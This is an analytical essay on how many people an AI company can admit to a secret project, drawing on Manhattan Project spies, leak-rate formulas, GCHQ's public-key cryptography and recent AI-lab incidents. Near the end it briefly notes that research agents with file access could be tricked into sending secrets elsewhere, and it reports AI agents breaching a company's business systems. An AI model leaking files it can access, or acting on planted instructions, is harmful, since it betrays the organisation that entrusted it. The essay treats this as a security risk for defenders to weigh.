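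Outsiders can learn much more from a model once it is on sale. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND report on protecting model weights, says in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* that there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract sensitive information from it. One risk is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model to imitate another model's answers, copying some of its abilities without copying its weights. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of doing this. A model that never leaves the company doesn't have this problem, which is one more reason internal deployment is so hard for outsiders to see.

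### Three spies at Los Alamos

The Soviet Union got its most valuable information from people who had every right to be in the building.

Klaus Fuchs was a German theoretical physicist and Communist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis. He began spying there while working on British bomb research, and continued after he joined the British team at Los Alamos. The most important information he passed on was the implosion design of the plutonium bomb, in which conventional explosives squeezed a plutonium core until it could sustain a chain reaction. He also passed on data about separating uranium. He spied for ideological reasons, though he later accepted some money, which he said was to prove his loyalty.

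Ted Hall had graduated from Harvard at 18 and was the youngest physicist on the project. In 1944, aged 19, he approached a Soviet representative in New York on his own initiative and offered his services. He told the Soviets that their country alone could be trusted with such a weapon, and that it should not have to face blackmail at a peace conference. He too gave them the implosion design.

David Greenglass, an Army sergeant and machinist, was a Communist who spied for a network run by his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. He knew far less physics than the other two, but he had access to parts, and he supplied a piece of the bomb's triggering mechanism along with rough sketches.

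Other spies included an engineer who handed over plans for a plant at Oak Ridge. The historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr, using a former KGB officer's notes from the agency's archives, estimate that the spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material in total. Well under one in a thousand of the project's workers were spies.

The project's security officers caught none of these three during the war. American codebreakers did most of the work of exposing them afterwards, by decrypting Soviet intelligence cables in a program called Venona. By 1949 they had decrypted cables describing a source whose movements matched Fuchs's. An MI5 officer questioned him several times and let him believe that he might keep his job at Britain's nuclear laboratory if he confessed, which he did in January 1950. His confession led investigators to his courier, Harry Gold, who had also collected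 material from Greenglass. Greenglass then testified against his sister Ethel and her husband Julius, and both were executed. Hall didn't confess, and the government could not charge him without revealing in court that it had broken the Soviet codes, so it let him go. The public learned about him only in 1995.

Compartments failed to stop Fuchs and Hall mainly because the implosion design was both the secret the Soviets most needed and what Los Alamos existed to produce. Need-to-know rules, properly applied, would still have let some physicists see it.

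Greenglass was closer to the kind of spy that compartments are designed to stop. He saw only fragments and could not have given the Soviets a bomb by himself. But they had several sources, and fragments from one could help confirm what another had supplied. Getting the implosion design from both Fuchs and Hall reassured them that it was not an FBI trick. That reassurance mattered a great deal to the leaders of the Soviet program, who had reason to think they would be executed if the first test failed.

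The Manhattan Project accepted some security risk, as Groves had with Oppenheimer's clearance, because many of the best scientists had left-wing sympathies. The FBI and Army intelligence shared responsibility for catching spies and had a poor relationship. Groves told Congress after the war that his security force had focused more on leaks and indiscretions than on finding disloyal people.

Counterintelligence did have some successes. In October 1942 a Communist Party official on the West Coast advised a member who worked at the Berkeley laboratory to stay in his job and learn about its secret work. Agents knew about the leak by February and identified the people involved. The laboratory dismissed them, and the Army drafted those it could and put them where it could watch them.

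These successes made the project overconfident. One agent had worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years to watch suspects. The official history praised this sort of ingenuity and concluded that prompt action had kept spies from passing on "any substantial amount" of information (Aftergood, 2014, *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*). The project had caught real spies and assumed there were no others. A company's security team could easily make the same mistake, since it also knows only about the cases it has found.

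Screening people by nationality would not have kept every spy out of the Manhattan Project. Fuchs was a foreigner, but Hall and Greenglass were both from New York. AI Frontiers reports that, by some measures, nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from China, so a company that excluded them would lose a lot of talent. The United States once deported the Chinese-born rocket engineer Qian Xuesen over accusations it never proved, and he went on to build missiles for China.

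Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a large number of secret documents from the National Security Agency in 2013. The agency now requires two authorized people to approve decisions involving sensitive data and high-risk tasks, and it monitors staff for unusual activity. These measures treat everyone as a possible risk, which is unpleasant, but they don't depend on guessing who will give away secrets as Hall did.

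### The arrest at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, federal authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. They accuse him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found the device around September 30, about two days after someone installed it. The department also says security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to enter it.

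Alfozan pleaded not guilty on November 6 to a single charge of intercepting oral communications, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The charge carries up to five years in prison. A judge has set the trial for January 20, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026).

It isn't clear that this was espionage. Alfozan's lawyer wrote in a motion for release that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that their investigation wasn't over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond in late November. Prosecutors have since asked to have him returned to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's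 *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

Strict limits on who can open a file don't protect conversations about its contents. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room*. But a recorder in that room could have picked up discussions of unreleased research, technical progress and dealings with governments, which executives often held there, according to the complaint.

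### How much the spies helped

The first Soviet bomb, tested on August 29, 1949, was a copy of the American plutonium bomb. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, the historian David Holloway says the best estimates are that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which would mean espionage saved two to three years. He doesn't think espionage could have replaced good scientists. The Soviets could use what they received because their own physicists were already advanced.

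Michael Gordin is less sure that the spies saved the Soviets any time. Soviet scientists repeatedly checked the stolen data and had to adapt it to their own conditions, and he leaves open whether this was faster than starting from scratch. But he accepts that the intelligence removed a lot of uncertainty.

Holloway's estimate is a historian's judgment, and nobody can rerun the Soviet program without the spies. Still, it seems more likely than not that the spies saved the Soviets a fair amount of time, because checking a design that works is usually easier than inventing one, even for people terrified of getting it wrong. The implosion design was also especially useful because it helped the Soviets get around the West's control of materials. The Americans and British had bought up most of the world's high-grade uranium ore. The simplest type of atomic bomb needed a lot of separated uranium-235,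 which the Soviets would have struggled to produce from poor ore. The same ore was good enough for making plutonium, but a plutonium bomb required implosion.

Gordin's doubt applies well to stolen algorithmic secrets. A rival that steals a training method has to work out whether the method is real and whether it will work on different chips and data, which may take months. The doubt applies much less well to model weights, which a thief can test by running the model.

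### Theft from outside

Soviet intelligence needed people at Los Alamos because the secrets were on paper and in physicists' heads. An AI company's secrets are on computers, so a thief may be able to steal some of them from another country.

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said it had not exposed model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to report security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards. Both accounts appear in eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026).

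Each company had an obvious interest in its own version, but the two do not contradict each other much. An intruder can get deep into a company's office systems without getting close to its models, which is some reassurance about the weights. But people discuss incidents, plans and disagreements in internal messages, and these may show who belongs to a secret group. Guarding the weights carefully does not protect those messages if the company runs the rest of its business on ordinary office software.

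The RAND report on model weights sets out five levels of security, from the first, which is enough to stop amateur hackers, to the fifth, which is meant to stop the most capable state agencies. These agencies may assign more than a thousand people to an operation, spend years on it, and combine hacking with recruiting employees and tampering with equipment before delivery. Nevo told AI Frontiers that only small groups working directly on the most advanced models would have to follow the strictest rules, since most work at an AI company doesn't require anyone to read the full weights. This is an advantage of keeping the group small, although according to the same article, people are the leakiest part of any security project.

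### People who leave

In 1944 the project's Chicago laboratory dismissed several employees suspected of dealing with a Soviet agent. One was a reserve officer, whom the Army called up and sent to northern Canada. Security officers later found highly classified material in his baggage, confiscated it and had him transferred to the Pacific, where he would have no opportunity to pass on what he knew.

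A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked for a Dutch contractor to a company that enriched uranium for power stations. He left in 1975 with designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and they became a foundation of Pakistan's nuclear weapons program. The Dutch had treated the work as a civilian business and had not guarded it like a weapons secret. Many AI companies started out in much the same way, as civilian businesses without the security of a weapons program.

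The clearest AI case so far is Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account while negotiating to become chief technology officer of a Chinese startup. He later founded his own AI company. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) gives this chronology. The files described the chips, hardware and software that Google uses to train large models. Ding took about a fifth as many pages as all the Manhattan Project's spies together, though page count is a crude measure of their value.

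In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

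Because spying on a weapons program carried heavy penalties, such as Fuchs's fourteen-year sentence, it attracted mostly people who believed in a cause. Someone who takes a company's files can expect a lighter sentence and perhaps a better job, so money is likely to be a more common motive at AI companies than it was at Los Alamos. Google eventually detected and reported an engineer's copying, but as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out, the material has not been recovered.

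Ding's copying began about nineteen months before he resigned. A company that checks only what people download in their last few weeks would have missed most of it.

Employees who leave also take tacit knowledge with them, usually legally. A researcher who takes no files will still remember which experiments failed, and California, where most American frontier AI companies are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that forbid people to join a competitor.

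### Warning signs for each route

Most of these signs have innocent explanations, and none proves that a secret has got out. Fuchs and Hall would have shown few of them, because their jobs gave them access to much of what they passed on.

- **Careless talk:** Colleagues outside the group know its project names, or people inside it suddenly stop reporting their own slips.
- **Press reports:** A journalist asks about a particular person or building, or several journalists ask the same odd question.
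- **Inference:** A well-known researcher stops publishing, or the group's hiring looks strange next to the company's public plans.
- **Spies:** Someone keeps turning up near meetings or asking for files that have nothing to do with their work, or hides an approach from an outsider.
- **Theft from outside:** An account is active when its owner is away, or a large amount of data moves somewhere for no reason that anyone can explain.
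- **Departing staff:** An employee copies files to a personal account or has an undeclared role at another company, perhaps long before they resign.

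## Estimating the chance of a leak from the size of the group

Nearly every leak from a secret project starts with someone who knows the secret, so each person a company admits adds some risk. A short formula can roughly estimate that added risk.

### How the risk grows with people and years

Suppose that every insider has the same small chance, r, of betraying the secret in any given year. The chance that one person keeps quiet for a single day is then about 1 − r/365. To keep quiet for T years, that person has to manage it on 365 × T days in a row. Multiplying all those daily chances together gives a number very close to exp(−rT), where exp is the exponential function. The secret survives only if all N people keep it, so the chances multiply again, to exp(−rNT). The chance of at least one leak is the remainder:

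chance of a leak = 1 − exp(−rNT)

When rNT is small, the chance of a leak is close to rNT, so doubling the number of people or years about doubles the risk. When rNT reaches 1, the chance of a leak is 63%, and adding people raises it less because the secret has probably leaked already.

Multiplying the chances is correct only if insiders act independently. Fuchs and Hall fit this fairly well, since they gave the Soviets the same bomb design without knowing about each other. Greenglass doesn't, because he spied for a network run by his brother-in-law. A scandal inside a company could give thirty people the same reason to call a journalist in the same week. If leaks cluster like this, then for the same average leak rate, a group is more likely to have no leaks than the formula implies, but it may have several at once.

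The formula also assumes that r never changes, so that someone who has kept a secret for ten years is as likely to leak it tomorrow as someone who has just joined. This is doubtful, because Fuchs was already a spy when he reached Los Alamos and Hall volunteered to spy within a year of arriving. If most betrayals come early, from people who were always likely to commit them, then thirty people who stay for three years are safer than ninety who stay for one year each, even though the formula gives both groups the same risk.

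### Grimes's rate from three scandals

The best-known attempt to measure r is by Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. David Robert Grimes, a researcher at Oxford, wanted to show that if large conspiracies such as a faked moon landing were real, someone would have exposed them by now. He estimated r from three real secrets:

- **PRISM**, the National Security Agency's internet surveillance program, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Grimes counted 30,000 people and six years.
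- **The Tuskegee syphilis study**, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from African-American men with the disease. He counted 6,700 people and 25 years, ending in 1972.
- **The FBI forensics scandal**, in which laboratory staff gave misleading scientific evidence in criminal cases. He counted 500 people and six years, ending in 1998.

Grimes assumed that each secret's chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time it came out, and he worked backwards to r, the chance of a leak per person per year. PRISM and Tuskegee both gave about 4 in a million. The FBI case gave 245 in a million, about sixty times as much. He used the lowest figure to be generous to the conspirators. At that rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% chance of exposure.

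His formula differs slightly from the one above because it caps expected leaks at one a year, however large the group. For a few dozen people, the cap makes no difference. For the 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965, it roughly doubles the time before exposure is 95% likely, from 1.8 years to the 3.7 he reports.

Grimes also mistakenly applied a formula for groups of constant size to groups that shrink as their members die. A reader, nmrqip, pointed this out three days after publication in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016). Because of the mistake, Grimes's graph showed that the chance that a secret had already come out fell in later years, which nmrqip compared to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes accepted the point the same day and fixed the equations in March in his *Correction* (2016). The mistake didn't affect his estimates of r or his results for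 groups of constant size.

The lack of data is a bigger problem. Another commenter on the same page objected that nobody could derive a general rate from three cases when the rate in one was more than fifty times the rates in the others. The journal's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none. That's true, but it offers little reassurance to a company that has to rely on one of them. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) reused the same basic model, including the assumption that r stays constant over time.

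### A second rate, from Los Alamos

Los Alamos gives a better estimate for a weapons secret. Historians now know of four Soviet spies there, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* names them as Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass and Oscar Seborer, an electrical specialist. If the laboratory had 2,500 staff for three years, that is four spies in 7,500 person-years, or about 5 in 10,000 per person per year.

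Both numbers probably make the rate too low. Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943 and did not reach about 2,500 people until the end of the war, a little over two years later. If it grew steadily, its staff had worked about 3,000 person-years by then, which would put the rate above 1 in 1,000.

Four is also a minimum. Until 1995 the public knew of only two spies at Los Alamos, according to *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019), the article that identified Seborer. The same calculation in 1994 would have given half the rate. An informant told the FBI about Seborer in 1955, after Seborer had moved to the Soviet Union, but the story stayed in classified files for more than sixty years.

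The table applies the rates to a small group and a large one, each keeping a secret for three years.

| Source of the rate | Rate per person per year | 30 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimes, lowest rate | 4 in a million | 0.04% | 1.2% |
| Grimes, FBI case | 2.5 in 10,000 | 2.2% | 52% |
| Los Alamos spies | 5 in 10,000 | 4.4% | 78% |

To keep the risk of a leak below 5% for five years, a group could admit at most about 20 people at the Los Alamos rate, or about 2,500 at Grimes's lowest rate.

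### Why the rates are a hundred times apart

Most of the difference comes from whom Grimes counted. He deliberately counted the whole staff of the NSA and the whole Public Health Service, because a larger group gives a lower estimated rate, although he acknowledged that far fewer people probably knew. If only 300 people at the NSA knew about PRISM, the same calculation gives about 4 in 10,000, close to the Los Alamos rate. The number 300 is only an illustration, but the FBI case also supports this explanation. Grimes counted just 500 people there and got a rate about half that of Los Alamos.

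One of Hagen's main objections in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) is that the size of an institution doesn't even roughly indicate how many people know its secrets. He thinks a fake moon landing might have needed only a few hundred people who could reveal the truth. With 300 people, Grimes's lowest rate gives a 6% chance of exposure in fifty years, instead of near certainty within four years.

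A company could easily make the same mistake in reverse by multiplying Grimes's lowest rate by the thirty people who know its secret. The result, 0.04%, is far too low, because Grimes's rate is per employee of a large agency, and most of those employees knew nothing about the secret. The Los Alamos rate has a milder version of this problem, since many of the laboratory's workers didn't know the whole project either.

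People who aren't in on a secret can still discover it and leak it. Hagen quotes the philosopher M. R. X. Dentith, who points out that people outside the wrongdoing exposed all three of Grimes's secrets. Snowden, for example, was a contractor who found out about the surveillance and objected to it. When a company counts N, it should include anyone who could open the files, such as system administrators, even if they have never read them.

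The two rates also measure different events. Grimes counted secrets that became public. The Los Alamos spies told one foreign government, which had good reason to keep quiet, so by his definition Los Alamos had no failures.

He assumed that any leak from an insider would expose a secret, but Hagen shows that this is wrong. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged in 2006 that his company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm. None of them had much effect, and Hagen thinks Snowden succeeded because he had proof. Peter Buxtun tried several times to expose the Tuskegee study before anyone took much notice. Counting only the successful attempts therefore underestimates how often insiders talk.

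Careless talk is much more common than spying. If about 100,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project in the two years from September 1943, its 1,500 leak investigations amount to roughly 7 or 8 per 1,000 person-years, about fifteen times the rate of spying at Los Alamos. The comparison is crude because some of the talk came from outsiders. At that rate, a group of thirty people would have about an even chance of at least one recorded slip in three years.

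### Secrets that never came out

Every secret in Grimes's sample had leaked, because he could not include secrets that people had kept. Hagen takes this point from the philosopher David Coady, who notes that nobody can give examples of secrets that are still secret, however many there are.

Counting only the groups known to have leaked can greatly inflate the estimated leak rate. Suppose 100 groups of 50 people each try to keep a secret for ten years, and the true leak rate is 1 in 10,000 per person per year. About five groups will leak, on average about halfway through. An outsider who knows only about those five will count five leaks in 1,250 person-years and estimate a rate of 40 in 10,000, which is forty times too high.

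Grimes admitted that his sample might be biased in this way. He replied that his other choices were so generous to the conspirators that the true rate was probably higher than his estimate, and he mentioned how quickly people exposed Watergate. But Watergate is another secret that came out, so it doesn't address the bias. His point about the generous choices is better, because counting 30,000 people when a few hundred knew could easily cancel out a fortyfold bias in the other direction, though nobody can check whether it does.

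The Los Alamos estimate has less of this problem because it includes everyone who worked there and kept quiet. But Los Alamos is famous partly because of its spies, and a laboratory with equally loose security and no known spies would attract less attention, so the estimated leak rate may be too high. Any undiscovered spies would bias it downward.

Some large secrets have also lasted much longer than the Los Alamos rate would suggest. At that rate, a program of 10,000 people would have about five betrayals a year, yet the Soviet Union hid a biological weapons program with thousands of staff for years. Differences in r can evidently matter more than differences in N, and a state that can imprison people and stop them from leaving can lower r in ways no company can.

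### The secret that outsiders found for themselves

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, kept a mathematical discovery secret in a small group, but academics found the same thing a few years later.

Public-key cryptography lets people exchange secret messages without agreeing on a key beforehand. Anyone can lock a message with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can unlock it. According to *Going to war over prime numbers* (Campbell, 1999), James Ellis, a mathematician at GCHQ, showed in January 1970 that this was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson soon found another.

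In 1976 two American researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published the method that Williamson had found, without knowing about GCHQ's work. According to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an NSA official wrote a memo that October concluding that the technique was no longer secret. Three other academics published Cocks's method within the next two years. GCHQ didn't publicly admit its own discovery until December 1997.

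GCHQ's claim to have been first looks sound. Some historians were unhappy that it had released only electronic versions of the old papers, which somebody could have altered, but the NSA's 1976 memo refers to a top-secret paper that Williamson wrote in 1974.

Nobody seems to have published how many people knew. If it was twenty, the Los Alamos rate gives a 7% chance of a leak by the end of 1976 and a 24% chance by the end of 1997. No insider is known to have given away the method, so the case fits the formula reasonably well. The history of the discovery was less well protected than the method. Diffie became suspicious in the early 1980s after remarks by Bobby Inman, a former NSA director. In 1982 he took Ellis to a pub and asked how Ellis had invented the technique. By Bomgardner's account, Ellis replied, "that is what you did. Who said I did?"

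GCHQ kept its people quiet and lost the secret anyway, because the formula covers only leaks. To include rediscovery, let d be the chance per year that outsiders find the same thing. The chance that the secret ends within T years becomes:

chance that the secret ends = 1 − exp(−(rN + d)T)

The size of the group has no effect on d. Suppose rivals need four years on average to rediscover a method, so that d is 0.25. With thirty insiders and the Los Alamos rate, the chance of losing the secret within three years is 55%. Cutting the group to ten lowers this only to 53%. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 in four months, which suggests that d can be much higher for AI training methods. Keeping the group very small therefore does little to protect an algorithmic secret that rivals are close to finding, but it does much more to protect model weights, which rivals can't rediscover.

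GCHQ also got little use out of its discovery. In 1976 Williamson wrote that he had come to doubt the whole theory. He wanted help from someone who knew more number theory, and he felt he didn't understand computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are to compute. An academic could have asked experts anywhere in the world. Campbell concludes that GCHQ's mathematicians never understood the importance of what they had found. According to the security newsletter Crypto-Gram, the first military device to use public-key cryptography was a telephone built in the mid-1980s, long after academics had published the idea.

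The discovery itself counts against Kantrowitz's view of secret organizations, but GCHQ's failure to develop it is close to what he would have expected.

### What changes at an AI company

Nobody has published a leak rate for AI companies, so any value of r is partly guesswork. There are several reasons to think r is higher at these companies than it was at Los Alamos.

Penalties are lighter, as the sentences of Fuchs and Linwei Ding showed, and an employee who tells a friend about an unreleased model will probably lose their job at worst. High pay gives employees more to lose, but a rival can also pay well, and may be able to get their knowledge through an ordinary job offer.

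People also change jobs more easily than they could in wartime, and they still know the secret after they leave. Suppose a company keeps its group at thirty but replaces a quarter of them every year. After three years, about 52 people know the secret, but the current access list includes only thirty of them. Including the time since each person left raises the total from 90 person-years to about 124, and the risk at the Los Alamos rate from 4.4% to 6%.

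Loyalty to a cause could raise or lower r. An AI researcher may believe the public should know about a dangerous model as strongly as the Los Alamos spies believed in their cause. In 2018, after news of the projects got out, Google employees publicly objected to Project Maven, which analyzed drone footage for the Pentagon, and Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. People who think their project is right will probably keep its secrets better, so a company that uses secrecy to hide bad conduct should expect a higher r.

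A cautious planner might assume a yearly leak rate of 5 in 1,000 per person, ten times the Los Alamos rate. A group of thirty would then have a 36% chance of a leak within three years. The assumed rate is a guess, but it seems a safer starting point than Grimes's lowest rate, and a company could revise it as it records its own leaks.

T is often shorter at an AI company, which lowers the chance of a leak. The AI Futures Project considers nine months the longest typical gap between building a frontier capability and announcing it. Over nine months, thirty people have a 1% chance of a leak at the Los Alamos rate and an 11% chance at ten times that rate. Dangerous model weights may need protection for much longer. Over ten years, thirty people have a 14% chance of a leak even at the Los Alamos rate.

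### Replacing insiders with AI agents

AI agents that can do research may let a company admit fewer people to a secret project. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day of human work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, estimates that in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

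These numbers don't mean that a company can remove 46% of its researchers. More than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks still needed a person or failed, and anyone who does that work has to understand the secret project. Success also varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that OpenAI says humans are still central to AI development. A company may also use the extra labor to do more research with the same number of people.

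Still, if AI agents let ten people do the work of thirty, the chance of a human leak over three years would fall from 4.4% to 1.5% at the Los Alamos rate, and from 36% to 14% at ten times that rate.

The formula doesn't work well for the agents themselves. An agent with access to secret files could send them to the wrong place, or an attacker could trick it into doing so. A trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others, so a thousand copies shouldn't be counted as a thousand independent people. It makes more sense to count them as a single insider with access to everything they can open, though nobody knows what r should be for that insider.

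### The price of one more person

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much admitting outside experts to check the work would raise the chance of a leak. At the Los Alamos rate, adding one person to a group of thirty for three years raises it by about 0.14 percentage points, and adding ten raises it from 4.4% to 5.8%. At ten times that rate, adding ten people raises it from 36% to 45%.

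Whether the added risk is worth taking depends on what the extra people can do. Williamson wanted a single number theorist, who by this estimate would have added very little risk and might have told GCHQ that its idea was worth using.

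## Dividing the work without losing the ability to catch errors

A company that has picked thirty people for a secret project still has to decide what they may tell one another. At most sites, the Manhattan Project told workers only what they needed to know for their own jobs, but it let scientists at Los Alamos discuss nearly everything with each other as long as they kept it on site.

### Groves's rule and Oppenheimer's exception

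The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History sums up the rule for almost everyone under Groves as "Stick to your knitting!" Groves was worried about spies, but he also understood, according to *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995), that the scientists were crucial but a great many other things also had to go right.

Many of those things were engineering and construction, where compartments often do little harm. A firm that makes pumps can test them against a specification and find leaks without learning what the pumps are for. Compartments become a problem when a part passes its own tests but becomes dangerous next to something in another compartment.

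Compartments suit research badly because nobody knows in advance who will need which facts. Oppenheimer accepted tight controls against the outside world but insisted on free communication within the laboratory. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes the rules he had set by June 1943. Conversation was unregulated, and people could read a document if it would help them work better or keep secrets more easily. Group leaders could release particular pieces of information, and division leaders could recommend general access for anyone with a clearance.

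The laboratory also held a weekly colloquium on its technical problems. Groves complained that people there discussed too much of the overall project, and Oppenheimer replied that the colloquium was good for morale. They compromised by admitting scientists and excluding technicians. Speakers sometimes left out numbers useful to an enemy, but anyone who attended regularly got a fairly complete picture of the laboratory's work.

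The compromise weakened security because it admitted Fuchs and Hall, who were both scientists, though it excluded machinists like Greenglass. Nobody can say how much the colloquium added to what Fuchs passed on, since he already knew a lot about implosion from his own job.

Groves continued to restrict communication between sites. He barred discussion at Los Alamos of production schedules and of engineering details from Chicago and Oak Ridge, although the laboratory needed the schedules to plan its work. Edward Condon, one of Oppenheimer's two senior administrators, resigned on April 26, 1943, because he thought the security rules would prevent effective contact with the rest of the project, according to *Here's your damned organization chart*. His concern was justified. In May a review committee noticed that Los Alamos had learned about uranium hydride, a possible bomb material, partly by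 accident. That summer the laboratory received vague and contradictory estimates of when uranium and plutonium would arrive. The Army agreed only in November to let Oppenheimer visit the Oak Ridge plants.

### Did compartments delay the bomb?

Szilard, who blamed compartmentalization for an eighteen-month delay, was not a neutral witness. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, Groves drafted a letter in October 1942 suggesting that the government intern Szilard as an "enemy alien", and later kept him under surveillance even though it had turned up nothing.

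The dates are a bigger problem for Szilard's estimate. Without an eighteen-month delay, the first test would have come in January 1944, only sixteen months after Groves took over. Even with free discussion, the project could hardly have built the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford and got them running in that time. If the project lost eighteen months, it must have lost many of them before Groves arrived.

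There is some evidence that compartmentalization made errors harder to catch. The government's uranium committee had been under strict compartmentalization rules since June 1940. For two years scientists in the American program considered only bombs that used slow neutrons. Such a bomb would fizzle, because the heat would push the uranium apart before much of it had split. The British worked out that a bomb needed fast neutrons, and in 1941 they sent the Americans their main findings in the MAUD report. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American committee, filed it away and kept it from his own scientists for five months, according to Ord. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British program, eventually flew to America to find out why nobody had replied.

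Briggs's committee was also badly run and short of money, so it might have been slow even without the secrecy. Uranium separation is a better example of Szilard's complaint. The project developed several separation methods in parallel, and realized only very late in the war that running them in sequence was much more efficient, because each worked best at a different stage of enrichment. The Navy had been developing one of them, thermal diffusion, largely apart from the Army's project. It couldn't produce bomb-grade uranium by itself but was good for the first step. Someone who knew the strengths of every method might have thought of combining them earlier, though nobody can say how many months that would have saved.

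Sharing a result across a boundary did fix one serious error. The British made the same kind of mistake about carbon as the Germans, but the Americans told them about it. A company wants its own compartments to work in roughly this way, letting corrections reach colleagues but not rivals.

### The green water at Oak Ridge

The best-known case of compartments creating a danger arose when Oak Ridge began preparing to purify uranium-235. The physicist Richard Feynman, who led a small group of theorists at Los Alamos, describes it in *Los Alamos From Below*.

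Senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium, but not how the bomb worked. Most people below them didn't know what the work was for. Even the word "uranium" was banned. Bill Wilcox, a chemist hired in 1943 who worked at the Y-12 plant there, knew the material he handled by the code name "Tuballoy", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2005)*.

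Oak Ridge kept mismeasuring how much uranium-235 its samples contained, even though Los Alamos sent instructions. Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, said he would have to go to Oak Ridge and see for himself. The Army refused at first because its policy was to keep all Los Alamos information in one place, but it gave way when Segrè insisted.

As he walked through the plant, he saw workers wheeling along a large container of green liquid, uranium nitrate dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle it the same way once it was purified. They said yes, why not? "Won't it explode?" he asked. The workers hadn't known that it could.

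The Army had considered the danger but had not accounted for the effect of water. Its officers knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, which Feynman gives as 20 kilograms "or whatever it was", and they reasoned that the plant would never hold that much. This was reasonable for metal, in which most of the neutrons are fast. In water, neutrons slow down as they bounce off hydrogen atoms, and slow neutrons are far better at splitting uranium-235, so a much smaller amount can go critical, meaning that it sustains a chain reaction. Feynman says a tenth as much, then corrects himself to a hundredth. Modern figures put it at roughly a sixtieth, with about 800 grams needed in water and 50 kilograms in a bare metal sphere.

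According to Feynman, the Army first took this as proof that it had been right to withhold information from Oak Ridge, because now everybody there was upset.

Oppenheimer had Segrè go through the whole plant and note where uranium would collect. Meanwhile, a group under Robert Christy calculated how much uranium could safely be kept in solution, and Feynman's group did the same for dry powder in boxes. Christy was supposed to deliver the results but caught pneumonia, so Feynman went instead. He found that the danger was greater than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a lot of boxes in one room but not the boxes against the other side of its wall. An ordinary wall doesn't stop neutrons, so the risk depended on the total amount of uranium in both rooms.

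The fixes were fairly simple. The plant could add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and keep the boxes farther apart. The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to tell the staff what to do without explaining the physics. Feynman thought people couldn't follow such rules reliably without understanding them. He used a version of a sentence Oppenheimer had given him for an emergency, saying that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed.

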